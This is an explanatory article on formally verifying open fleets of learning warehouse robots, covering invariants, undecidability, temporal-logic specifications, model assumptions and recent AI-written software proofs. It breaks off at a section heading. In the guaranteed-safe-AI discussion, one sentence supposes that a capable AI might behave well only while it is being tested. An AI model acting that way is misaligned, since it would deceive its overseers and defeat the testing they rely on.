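# What can be formally verified in open, changing systems of robots that learn

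## What verification means, and why more complex systems resist it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that every possible behaviour of a system meets a stated requirement. A computer usually checks the proof and often finds it too. The method began with computer programs and circuits. Its use on robots that make their own decisions is more recent, but *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025), a survey of work from 2007 to 2024, describes it as now a sub-discipline with its own conference tracks.

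The usual alternative to formal verification is testing. Each test examines one behaviour, so even after ten thousand successful runs, the next could fail. Testing is good enough for many engineered products. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, argue that autonomous robots need something stronger, because they depend on complex decision-making software and increasingly work where a failure can injure people.

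A proof covers every behaviour of a mathematical description of a system, not of the system itself, and it holds only under conditions that someone has to write down. Both the description and the conditions are hard to get right when the robots learn, belong to different owners, and join or leave at will. For some classes of system, no general method of proof can exist.

### Robots sharing a passage

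Take a warehouse in which a passage one lane wide connects two halls. Robots of several companies use it. A gate admits one robot at a time. Each robot sets its own speed with a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of numerical parameters that a training procedure has fitted to example data. New robots arrive, others leave for good, and every so often a company updates its networks. The operator of the warehouse has three requirements:

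- Exclusion: two robots are never in the passage together.
- Progress: every waiting robot eventually crosses.
- Stopping: each robot stops before an obstacle.

Such a sentence becomes a *specification* when it is precise enough to prove or disprove. The sentence about exclusion is almost precise enough already, but the one about stopping still needs a definition of "obstacle".

The proof then concerns a *model*, a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. A small model of the gate will do for exclusion. Each robot is away, waiting or crossing. The gate is free or taken. At the start it is free and nobody is crossing. Three kinds of step are possible:

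1. A robot that is away starts waiting.
2. If the gate is free, one waiting robot starts crossing and the gate becomes taken.
3. A crossing robot leaves the passage and is away again, and the gate becomes free.

To prove exclusion, we look for an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. The invariant here is that exactly one robot is crossing when the gate is taken, and none is crossing when it is free. This holds at the start, and arrivals do not affect it. An admission changes the gate from free to taken and the number of robots crossing from zero to one, and a departure reverses both changes. The condition therefore always holds, so at most one robot is ever crossing. The requirement "at most one robot is crossing" is too weak to be the invariant by itself, because it allows a state in which the gate is free while one robot is crossing, and the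 gate could then admit a second. That state never actually arises, but the weaker condition does not rule it out. The proof does not depend on the number of robots, so it applies to a fleet of any size.

A verification method is *sound* if it never declares a faulty system correct, and *complete* if it never fails to prove a system that is correct. A tool that tries only the requirement itself as an invariant is sound, because any system that passes meets the requirement. It is incomplete, because it cannot prove that this gate meets the requirement, even though it does. In the warehouse, an unsound tool risks a collision, while an incomplete one may keep a good robot out of service.

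An *assumption* is a condition on the surroundings or on other components without which the proof does not apply. The gate model rests on two unstated assumptions, that no robot enters without permission and that the exit sensor never reports a departure too early. If a robot drives through the closed gate, two robots may meet in the passage even though the proof contains no error. The same is true of physical assumptions. A robot moving at speed *v* with brakes that slow it at rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, which is 2 metres at 2 m/s and 1 m/s². On a wet floor that halves the braking rate, it needs 4 metres and will hit a pallet 3 metres ahead, despite a valid proof that it stops in time if it brakes at 1 m/s². Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) note in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that for many complex systems a proof about the system itself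 may be impossible, so engineers have to verify a model of it instead.

### Safety and liveness

Exclusion and progress require different kinds of proof. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of executions. A system has the property if all of its executions lie in the set.

A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens. Formally, every execution that violates the property has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Exclusion is a safety property because the violation is complete the moment a second robot enters the passage, and a recording would show it. Stopping is also a safety property, since a collision happens at an identifiable moment.

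A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the property. A robot that has waited for three days may still cross on the fourth, so no finite recording can disprove "every waiting robot eventually crosses". Adding a deadline, as in "every waiting robot crosses within ten minutes", makes it a safety property, because a recording of a robot that waits longer than ten minutes shows a violation.

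An operator needs both kinds. A gate that never opens satisfies exclusion perfectly, and a robot that never moves will never run into anything.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For any property *P*, let *S* contain every execution whose finite beginnings can all be continued into an execution in *P*. This is the smallest safety property that includes *P*. Let *L* contain the executions in *P* and those outside *S*. An execution is then in *P* exactly when it is in both *S* and *L*. *L* is a liveness property because any finite beginning either has a continuation in *P*, which is also in *L*, or has none, in which case all its continuations are outside *S* and therefore in *L*. One can therefore split any requirement in two, and prove the safety part with an invariant and the liveness part with a quantity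 that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever.

The gate modelled above fails the progress requirement because it may admit robots A and B in turn forever while robot C waits. C is guaranteed a turn if the gate keeps a first-come, first-served queue and admits the next robot whenever the passage is free, and if every crossing robot eventually leaves. The number of robots ahead of C, in the queue or in the passage, then falls by one with each departure and never rises, because newcomers join behind C. When it reaches zero, the gate admits C. If a robot breaks down in the passage, however, the assumption that every crossing robot leaves is false, and every robot in the queue waits indefinitely.

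### From one fixed component to an open fleet that learns

The gate is a program with two states that never changes. Everything else in the warehouse adds something that a model has to represent.

Motion adds continuous quantities, such as position and speed. These are real numbers, so a computer cannot list the states one by one, and the model needs differential equations alongside the program logic.

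The neural network adds a learned function. A programmer can state what each line of a hand-written speed rule is for, but a trained network has no such parts, so a proof has to work through the arithmetic of its parameters. If the network interprets camera images, the specification is missing too, because no one has a formula for which patterns of pixels show a pallet. In *Assured Autonomy*, a report from a series of expert workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) expected that engineers might formally verify a robot's control module but that verification of neural perception "would necessarily be statistical". Once the network drives the robot, small errors can also build up through feedback, because each chosen speed changes the robot's position, which changes the network's next input.

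The operator cannot inspect other companies' robots, so the model has to replace each of them with an assumption about how it behaves. Adler, Elberzhager and colleagues study such systems in *A Research Roadmap for Trustworthy Dynamic Systems of Systems*, written for the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE. Different organisations manage the parts of these systems, each part could also work alone, and new features arrive constantly. They warn that the number of possible interactions grows exponentially with the number of connected systems, and that the whole can behave in ways that no part does. Their example is a traffic jam, which travels backwards along the road while the cars drive forwards. A similar problem arises in the passage when robots queue at both ends and the queue at the far end blocks the spot where a crossing robot has to come out. The crossing robot cannot leave, so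 the gate stays taken and the queue cannot move. The assumption behind the progress proof is then false, even though every robot has followed its rules.

The conventional way to argue that a system is safe is to collect evidence until it supports a strong case. Adler and colleagues consider this "probably not feasible" for high-risk systems of this kind, partly because much of the evidence appears only in operation. Their expert judgement is based on workshops and a literature review. It concerns safety arguments in general and does not establish a limit on what can be proved.

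In an open fleet, the number of robots is unknown. A fleet of five robots needs only one model, but if robots may come and go without limit, there is a separate model for every fleet size, and the proof must cover all of them. The proof of the gate invariant covers every size without extra work because the invariant counts only crossing robots. Requirements that depend on which robots meet are harder to prove, unless there is a cutoff, a fleet size such that checking systems up to that size is enough to settle the question for all larger ones.

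Finally, updates replace the function that the proof was about. Topcu and colleagues see this as the most remarkable difference from conventional safety-critical systems, since the properties of the robot and its environment that a proof relies on change while the robot runs. They recommend verifying provisionally and then continually re-checking the assumptions.

An operator can avoid some of these difficulties by restricting the system, and much of the practical skill lies in choosing the restrictions. For example, capping a fleet at twenty robots bounds its size, and freezing the robots' neural networks keeps their learned behaviour from changing. The fleet still has continuous motion and third-party components.

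### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some of these additions only make a proof take more work, while others create questions that no general algorithm can answer. The standard example of such a question is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input.

Suppose a program H always answers this correctly and always finishes. A program is a text, so one program can take another, or itself, as input. We could then write a program D that takes a program text *p* and runs H to find out whether *p* stops when its input is *p*. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop, and if H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about D and cannot exist as supposed.

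Alan Turing's original argument of 1936–7 had the same core. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, he considered machines that are meant to print digits without end, and showed that a machine for identifying the ones that do would fail on its own description. From this he derived that no algorithm can decide, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. This second result is close to robotics because "the machine never prints 0" is a safety property of the same form as "the robot never touches the obstacle".

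A problem is *decidable* if some algorithm always stops with the correct answer for every instance. The halting problem is undecidable but *semi-decidable*, because anyone who runs a program that halts will eventually see it halt. Detecting safety violations in a model that moves in discrete steps is also semi-decidable. A systematic search will eventually find any violation that exists, but it may run forever on a correct system with infinitely many states.

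Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, drew a far more general conclusion. Take any property of what programs produce that some programs have and others lack. No general method can decide, from the text of a program, whether it has that property. In modern form the argument is a reduction, which means a translation of a problem already known to be undecidable into the new one. Say that a program which never produces anything lacks the property, and that some program G has it. To find out whether *p* stops on input *x*, build a program that first runs *p* on *x*, throws the result away and then does whatever G does. If *p* stops, the combined program produces what G produces and has the property. If *p* never stops, it produces nothing and lacks it. A method for deciding the property would therefore solve the halting problem. (If the silent program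 has the property, exchange "has" and "lacks".)

The theorem concerns what a program produces, not its text. Whether the text contains the word "brake" is easy to decide. A robot controller computes each command in a fraction of a second and never hangs, but Rice showed that considering only functions that always return a value does not remove the difficulty. Neither does considering only primitive recursive functions, which are roughly the programs in which every loop has a known length before it starts. "Does this controller ever command more than 2 m/s?" is a question about all the values a program will ever produce, and if the controller's memory has no limit, no algorithm can answer it for every controller.

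### A machine with two counters

Undecidability does not need elaborate programs. In the early 1960s Marvin Minsky showed that a machine with two counters, each holding a whole number from zero upwards, can carry out any computation. Dudenhefner (2022), in *Certified Decision Procedures for Two-Counter Machines*, uses a version with two kinds of instruction. One adds 1 to a counter and goes on to the next line. The other looks at a counter: if it is zero, the machine goes on to the next line, and otherwise it subtracts 1 and jumps to a given line. The machine halts when it arrives at a line that does not exist. One of the paper's examples has four lines:

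| Line | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 0 | Add 1 to counter 1 |
| 1 | If counter 0 is positive, subtract 1 from it and jump to line 5 |
| 2 | Add 1 to counter 0 |
| 3 | If counter 0 is positive, subtract 1 from it and jump to line 0 |

If counter 0 starts at 3, line 0 adds 1 to counter 1, line 1 lowers counter 0 to 2 and jumps to line 5, and the machine halts after two steps. If counter 0 starts at 0, line 0 again adds 1 to counter 1, but line 1 now passes on to line 2 because counter 0 is 0. Line 2 raises counter 0 to 1, and line 3 lowers it back to 0 and jumps to line 0. Each round of four steps leaves counter 0 unchanged and adds 1 to counter 1. The machine therefore runs forever without repeating a configuration, and a tool that checks for repeated configurations would never detect the loop.

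A few lines of reasoning settle this program. No algorithm settles all programs of the kind: halting is undecidable for two-counter machines.

A warehouse can contain such a machine if it has two parking bays of unlimited size, which serve as the counters, and a dispatcher program that can send a robot into a bay, call one out, and continue at a different line depending on whether a robot came. Whether such a dispatcher ever finishes is undecidable in general, even though the robots only park and leave. Exact positions and speeds can also serve as unlimited counters, since a real number has unlimited digits. Verifying control loops that contain a neural network is also undecidable in general.

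### What undecidability leaves open

These theorems rule out only an algorithm that always stops and gives the right answer for every system in the class. Rice added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." The invariant for the gate and the argument about the four-line program are both such special methods.

Restricting the class of machines also helps. Suppose each parking bay holds at most 50 robots and the dispatcher halts if a bay overflows. A dispatcher with four lines then has 4 × 51 × 51 = 10,404 possible configurations. If it is still running after that many steps, it has repeated a configuration and will never halt, so a finite simulation can decide whether it halts. Dudenhefner found that halting is also decidable in a less obvious case, reversible machines, in which no two different configurations lead to the same next one. The four-line program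 is reversible. Whenever such a machine returns to line 0, it matters only whether each counter is zero or positive, so an algorithm has four cases to track and can decide halting quickly. But Kenichi Morita had shown earlier that halting is undecidable for reversible machines with a somewhat richer set of instructions. Small details of a model can thus determine whether halting is decidable, which is useful to check before buying a verification tool.

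The most common approach is to accept a method that is sound but incomplete. An *over-approximation* replaces the real behaviours with a simpler set that contains all of them and perhaps some impossible ones. Suppose the model allows a robot to choose any speed up to 2 m/s at any moment, regardless of what its network would choose. If the robot stops in time under that assumption, it stops in time with every network that respects the limit, so nobody needs to analyse the network's parameters. If it does not, the result is inconclusive, because the real network may always slow down near obstacles. On an undecidable class, every method must lack soundness, completeness or the guarantee that it finishes, and soundness is the property to keep where people may get hurt.

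### Undecidable and merely expensive

Many verification questions are decidable but too hard to answer in practice. Complexity theory classifies them by how the time or memory needed grows with the size of the problem. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in that a fast algorithm for one would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical one is deciding whether several robots, each running its own small finite-state program, can reach a forbidden combination of states. The known algorithms for both kinds of problem take exponential time in the worst case.

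In the gate model, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of robots. With three states per robot, ten robots have 59,049 combinations, twenty have about 3.5 billion and forty have about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. Checking every combination for forty robots would take almost 400 years at a billion per second. But if the robots are interchangeable, it is enough to know how many are away, waiting and crossing, which leaves only 861 cases for forty robots. A better method or a faster computer can help when a problem takes too long to compute. If the problem is undecidable, neither is enough, and one has to change the model, narrow the class of systems or accept a method that sometimes fails to answer.

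Every real controller has finite memory, so questions about its program are decidable in principle. This is of little practical help, because even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that some computable functions would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide.

### Where the robotics community sees the difficulty

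Proofs and algorithms require an existing model and specification. Leahy and colleagues think much of the difficulty with autonomous systems arises before these are in place. Their paper, the consensus view of a roadmap group within the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, divides verification into requirements, models and tools. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* uses the same division. The roadmap group largely treats the verification of AI components as a separate subject, so the problems it describes would arise even in robots without neural networks.

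It names two main difficulties. The first is uncertainty, especially about what the environment contains. Designers cannot model a hazard that nobody has thought of, so they must rely on expectations about what could happen. An assembly-line robot avoids this problem because its surroundings are strictly controlled, so the group calls it automated and reserves "autonomous" for machines in unpredictable settings. The second difficulty is context. Robots among people have legal, ethical and social obligations. Engineers used to handle these at design time, but must now turn them into requirements on behaviour that a proof can address.

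Leahy and colleagues write that "there may be properties that are not decidable", referring to requirements that existing specification languages cannot yet express. They offer no proof. Going by the older theorems, the remark is if anything too cautious, because two parking bays and a dispatcher are already enough to make some properties undecidable.

The group also points out that a requirement can be clear to a person but useless to a proof tool. One of its examples is a limit of one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Collecting the statistics to confirm it would mean running unverified vehicles for a very long time. Engineers instead have to derive requirements for the sensors, the brakes and the control system, and then show that meeting these would also meet the original one. For "Each robot stops before an obstacle", they must specify how large an object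 the sensor must detect, from how far away, and how soon after detection the brakes must act.

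## Stating the requirement and the assumptions about the world

Before a proof tool can check that "every waiting robot eventually crosses", someone has to rewrite the sentence in a formal language. This is usually temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with a few operators about time. Two of them cover most of what the warehouse operator wants. □P ("always P") is true if P holds now and in every later state. ◇P ("eventually P") is true if P holds now or in at least one later state. Wayne (2026) explains the same two operators for TLA+, a specification language for concurrent systems, in *What TLA+ can and can't check*. The other symbols needed here are ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then".

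### The three requirements as formulas

Exclusion becomes, for every pair of robots A and B:

□ ¬(crossing(A) ∧ crossing(B))

Read aloud, this is "Always, A and B are not both crossing."

Progress becomes, for every robot A:

□ (waiting(A) → ◇ crossing(A))

The formula □(waiting(A) → ◇ crossing(A)) means "always, if A is waiting, then eventually A is crossing." The □ at the front is easy to forget, but without it the formula covers only the first moment. If A is away at that moment, a gate that never opens satisfies the formula. The order of operators also matters. □◇ crossing(A) means that A keeps crossing again and again forever, while ◇□ crossing(A) means that from some moment on A stays in the passage forever.

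Even this short formula causes problems when robots can leave the fleet. Suppose A's battery fails while it is waiting and staff remove it permanently. A never crosses, so the system has violated the requirement, although the gate worked correctly. The operator could weaken the formula to □ (waiting(A) → ◇ (crossing(A) ∨ gone(A))), "always, if A is waiting, then eventually A is crossing or gone". But a gate that never opens satisfies this weaker requirement if every waiting robot eventually leaves. The logic does not determine which departures should excuse a failure to cross, so someone has to decide.

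Stopping takes several attempts. □ ¬touching(A), "always, A is not touching an obstacle", fails as soon as somebody leans a box against a parked robot. A better version is:

□ (moving(A) → ¬touching(A))

"Always, if A is moving, it is not touching an obstacle." No robot can guarantee this either. If a box falls from a shelf half a metre ahead of a robot that travels at 2 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s², the robot needs 2 metres to stop and hits the box. The formula therefore needs an assumption. Let clear(A) mean that no obstacle appears less than 3 metres ahead of A, which leaves 2 metres for braking and 1 metre, or half a second, for reacting. The requirement is then:

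□ clear(A) → □ (moving(A) → ¬touching(A))

The requirement "If the way ahead is always clear, then always, if A is moving, it is not touching an obstacle" has a loophole. If a box falls too close at five in the afternoon, the assumption is false for the whole execution, so the requirement is met even if A collided with something at nine that morning. One can instead require the robot to avoid contact at least until the assumption first fails. That version still allows every collision after the first falling box, so a careful engineer would add a rule for when the obligation starts again.

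Engineers do not have to write temporal logic themselves. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) describes FRET, a tool that translates requirements from a restricted form of English into temporal logic. This prevents notation errors, but an engineer who overlooked a case, such as the falling box, would still leave it out when writing in English.

Some requirements do not fit this kind of logic. The companies might want the gate to be impartial, meaning that it would have admitted the robots in the same order if they had belonged to different owners. Under Alpern and Schneider's definition of a property, each execution passes or fails by itself. Impartiality depends on comparing two executions, so no single recording can show whether it holds. Computer scientists call such a requirement a hyperproperty, and it needs a different logic and different tools.

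### People in pixels

The formulas use words like "touching" and "obstacle" as if it were known when they apply. This is nearly true at the gate, because a sensor at each end reports who enters and leaves. But a robot that has to stop for people can detect them only with its camera and other sensors.

A small colour image of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 numbers. A definition of "there is a person ahead" would have to classify every possible combination of these numbers as showing a person or not, even when the person is kneeling, wrapped in a rain cape or half hidden by a shelf. Nobody has such a definition. Developers train a detector on images that people have labelled, but the labels give the right answer only for those images. Without a definition that covers all other images, no one can prove that the detector is correct.

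Parts of correct vision can be specified. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, mention earlier work that verified how a driving network's steering angle responds when the image is rotated. They consider properties that extend over time more important, such as object permanence, which means that a person who was 3 metres ahead a moment ago cannot have vanished. Such conditions catch some errors, but a detector that never reports anybody also satisfies object permanence.

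The usual solution is to keep the word "person" out of the theorem and put it into an assumption, such as "whenever a person is within 7 metres ahead, the detector reports it within a tenth of a second". The proof starts from the detector's report. The assumption is precise enough to test, and statistical methods can estimate how often it fails. Leahy and colleagues use a similar example, "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". They point out that it combines what the system perceives, what it decides and how it moves, each of which has its own kind of description. Verifying any one of them may be feasible, but connecting the results is harder.

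### Reasonable conduct

Even a robot with perfect vision needs a rule for how to behave around others. Leahy and colleagues observe that we expect human decision-makers to act reasonably, but that what is obviously reasonable to a person is very hard to write down as requirements. A trajectory contains only positions and speeds over time, with no label for whether the motion is considerate or reckless.

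The best-known attempt to supply a definition comes from road traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules that they called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One rule fixes the distance that a car must keep from the car in front. If the rear car travels at speed *v* and the front car at speed *w*, the smallest safe distance is

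*d* = *vr* + ½*ar*² + (*v* + *ar*)²/2*b* − *w*²/2*B*

or zero if this comes out negative. Here *r* is the rear car's response time, during which it may still be accelerating at up to *a*. After that it brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The front car brakes at a rate of at most *B*. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance that the front car covers while it stops.

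One warehouse robot might follow another down a hall, both moving at 2 m/s. With a response time of half a second, *a* and *b* both 1 m/s², and *B* 2 m/s², the required distance is 1 + 0.125 + 3.125 − 1 = 3.25 metres. The rule makes it possible to calculate whether a vehicle is following too closely, and a car that keeps the distance and responds as required does not run into the one ahead.

Four numbers now define what counts as "reasonable". Suppose the front robot hits a fallen shelf and stops dead. The last term disappears and the safe distance becomes 4.25 metres, so a robot following at 3.25 metres may crash. Under the rules, the following robot is not to blame, because it did not have to expect braking harder than 2 m/s². One could choose *B* large enough to cover the shelf, but robots that allow for every conceivable event keep such long gaps that traffic slows down. The operator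 or a regulator has to decide where to set the limit, because the proof only shows what follows from it.

### The operational design domain

Assumptions about the surroundings soon become numerous, and the car industry has a name for the list. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions under which designers intend an automated driving system to work, for example types of road, weather, time of day and kinds of traffic. For a proof, it is the "if" part of the theorem. The warehouse's list might contain these entries:

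| Condition | What the proof uses it for | An event that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The floor is dry and level | The brakes slow a robot by at least 1 m/s² | A pallet of drinks leaks |
| Obstacles are at least 20 cm high | A laser scanner mounted at 20 cm detects them | Someone leaves a flat pallet, about 15 cm high, on the floor |
| People walk no faster than 1.5 m/s | Nobody who comes into view at 6.75 metres can touch a robot that is still moving | A worker runs for the phone |
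| Robots enter the passage only with permission | Exclusion | A new company's robot uses a different radio protocol |

The 6.75 metres is the sum of two distances. A robot that reacts in half a second and then brakes from 2 m/s at 1 m/s² travels 3 metres in 2.5 seconds. In the same time a person walking towards it covers 3.75 metres.

A narrower domain makes the proof easier but the result less useful. If the operator bans people from the hall, the third condition is no longer needed, but the warehouse can't employ anyone there. Leahy and colleagues find the idea of a domain helpful for vehicles because roads are relatively structured, but think it needs more work for places like people's homes, which vary in other ways.

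The list contains only conditions that somebody has thought of. Shiny plastic film around a pallet might deflect the scanner's beam. If no entry mentions reflective surfaces, a hall full of them meets every listed condition, and the robot is still inside its specified domain when it hits the pallet. Leahy and colleagues distinguish this case, in which the model misrepresents the domain, from one in which the robot has left its domain, and call for methods that can tell the two apart. Checking the listed conditions during operation detects the leak and perhaps the runner, but it includes a check for reflective film only if someone foresaw that problem.

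### Why a proof about a model does not carry over by itself

A proof shows that every execution of the model satisfies the requirement. To conclude the same about the machine, one also needs every behaviour of the machine, described in the model's terms, to be an execution of the model. These are two separate claims:

behaviours of the machine ⊆ executions of the model ⊆ executions that meet the requirement

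The second inclusion is a theorem. The first is a claim about a physical object, so it has to be supported by measurement and experience. It is more likely to be true if the model allows a wider range of behaviour. "The robot brakes at exactly 1 m/s²" is almost certainly false of any real robot, while "the robot brakes at between 0.8 and 1.5 m/s²" may well be true. But with the wider range, the proof must allow 2.5 metres instead of 2 metres for braking from 2 m/s.

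Luckcuck calls the difference between a design-time model of the environment and the real world the "reality gap", and he considers the environment arguably the biggest challenge from outside the system. He also cites a study in which Sotiropoulos and colleagues used a low-fidelity simulation to reproduce all but one of the 33 bugs that had appeared in a field test of one robot. The result suggests that crude simulations can help find faults, but it is weaker support for using them in proofs, because a proof needs a model that includes all relevant behaviour, and the 33 bugs include only faults that the field test had already revealed.

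For the software inside the machine, the first inclusion can be partly proved if a program translates the code into the model by fixed rules. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, warn in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) against letting a language model write the translation freely. They describe a benchmark in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had to write a TLA+ model of Etcd, a program that keeps copies of data consistent across several computers. Claude returned essentially the textbook protocol from the original research paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Leading language models almost always produced valid TLA+, but their results scored only about 46% on agreement with the real program.

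Fulton and colleagues identify three assumptions that tools for verifying computer-controlled physical systems usually make. All three are strained in the warehouse.

The first assumption is that the designer has a symbolic description of the surroundings in advance, such as the positions of all relevant obstacles within a known error. A robot with a camera has to work these positions out from images. Fulton and colleagues tried to solve this problem in a simple setting, the Atari game *Road Runner*. Their system compared the screen with stored pictures of the dangerous objects, read off where they were, and ruled out unsafe moves. They say that this does not establish that the picture matching is reliable. Matching is also easier in a game that draws its coyote from a small stock of pictures than in a warehouse, where the workers' appearance varies.

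The second assumption is that the designer knows how every agent, including the controlled robot, makes decisions. The model may leave choices open, but it must include every action an agent might take. The warehouse operator has no list of every action the other companies' robots might take.

The third assumption is that the equations of motion are accurate enough to predict how each action changes positions and speeds. Fulton and colleagues give a rule for a car approaching a stop sign that permits acceleration only if enough distance remains to brake afterwards. For a robot at 2 m/s that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and makes a new decision every tenth of a second, their rule requires 2.41 metres. On a wet floor that halves the braking rate, the correct figure is about 4.6 metres. A robot that still uses the dry figure can accelerate when it is too close to an obstacle to stop afterwards,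 even though the rule has been proved. Fulton and colleagues recommend checking such assumptions continually while the system runs.

### AI-written proofs of ordinary software

Until recently, an operator who accepted all these conditions still had to put a lot of effort into the proof. For ordinary software, that effort has fallen sharply. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods firm, describe how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

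The starting point was a collection of existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds random data into a library and watches for crashes. Such a program supplies most of a specification, since it already fixes which functions to call and what counts as a failure. Claude proved that no failure occurs for any input in a given range, where the fuzz test had only tried some. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the exact conditions:

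- The theorems cover 239 entry points, meaning 239 such test programs. They do not cover everything the 123 libraries can do.
- Each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code).
- This holds for every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.
- The proofs concern compiled programs for RISC-V, a type of processor, so nobody has to trust the compiler.
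- Each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, in a mathematical model of a Linux process.

The work took a few weeks. The proofs have about 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), on the Russian technology site OpenNET, gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. No person needs to read the proofs, because the proof checker Rocq verified every step. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. As OpenNET notes, the formal model leaves out multithreading, libraries loaded while a program runs, and faulty hardware.

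Others have since proved more than the absence of crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, a Google DeepMind project, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved that the machine code of the encryption library used by the messenger Signal has the main security properties of the Signal protocol. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust, or one line for every 250 lines of proof. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux process on x86, a type of processor that is harder to model than RISC-V but much more common.

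Tolmach and Klaus compare the new results with seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C that took experts years to verify. The comparison makes the new results look slightly better than they are, because the seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires, which is much more than showing that it doesn't crash. Still, a warehouse operator can now reasonably ask for a proof about the gate's actual machine code, which would have been excessive a few years ago.

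The operator has to choose what to prove. A gate program that admits two robots at once may run for years without a crash. A proof that the program admits only one robot at a time would still depend on the exit sensor working correctly.

Mistakes in specifications also matter more when proofs are easy to produce, and such mistakes are common. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark for writing verified programs, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's makers had accepted. In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, an AI system had to formalise the faulty step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). It declared *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal statement is trivially true and can be proved, even though the original step is wrong.

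The stopping requirement can fail in the same way. If somebody mistypes the assumption so that obstacles must appear both more than 3 metres and less than 2 metres ahead, every robot satisfies the formula, including one without brakes. A simple precaution is to ask the tool for an execution in which the assumption holds and the robot meets an obstacle. If there is none, the theorem is worthless. This check cannot detect an assumption that is possible but untrue of the building.

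### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Researchers disagree more broadly about how far proofs can extend into the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers of powerful AI systems should give guarantees with three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in the model. If the model contains probabilities, the result is an upper limit on the probability of harm.

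One argument for formal proof is that testing can mislead, because a capable system might behave well only while someone is testing it. A proof can be trusted without trusting whoever wrote it, because a small program can check each step. One could therefore use an untrusted AI to find the proof, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind have now done for software.

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that nobody can supply the world model. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which a prover could derive what will happen. Even with such rules, the prover would need accurate data about the initial state of the world, which are very hard to get. He was puzzled that prominent supporters of the approach gave so little weight to limits that engineers had understood for decades. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI,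 makes the same point about biology. Proving that an AI's output cannot cause biological harm would require something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since even much of the RNA in the human body is unidentified. The speaker welcomes verified software but does not consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

Defenders of the approach conceded that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence of difficulty. They expected AI to make proofs far easier to produce, and to make attackers so powerful that testing would no longer be adequate for systems in use. Events have supported the first prediction. But neither prediction addresses Dickson's objection, because easier proofs do not supply the missing biological knowledge.

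Over-approximation is a better answer, but only where a crude limit still permits useful actions. For the stopping requirement, an upper limit on walking speed replaces a theory of human behaviour. That limit still permits useful actions in the warehouse, though it requires longer gaps. For a newly designed molecule, the only safe limit that present knowledge supports may be "this could harm anyone", which rules out every molecule. Dickson's objection is therefore strong for biology and much weaker for machines in a controlled building, where the operator can measure the floor, limit the speeds and lock the doors.

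The British government's research funding agency ARIA put £59 million into developing the idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, which it launched with Dalrymple as director. The plan was to have experts and AI systems build a world model of a particular field, and then to accept an AI controller for that field only with a proof. These fields were to include electricity grids and supply chains, for which engineers already have usable models. The software proofs of 2026 make the proof step much easier, but building a model of a grid still requires people who know the grid to decide what the model must contain and to measure whether it is right.

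## Verifying the motion and control logic of one robot without learning

A robot that runs only hand-written software is the easiest case in the warehouse. Its control logic decides when to wait, drive and brake, and its motion follows simple physics. An algorithm can always verify the logic without the motion, even with timers added, but this is usually no longer true once the model includes motion.

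### Control logic with finitely many states

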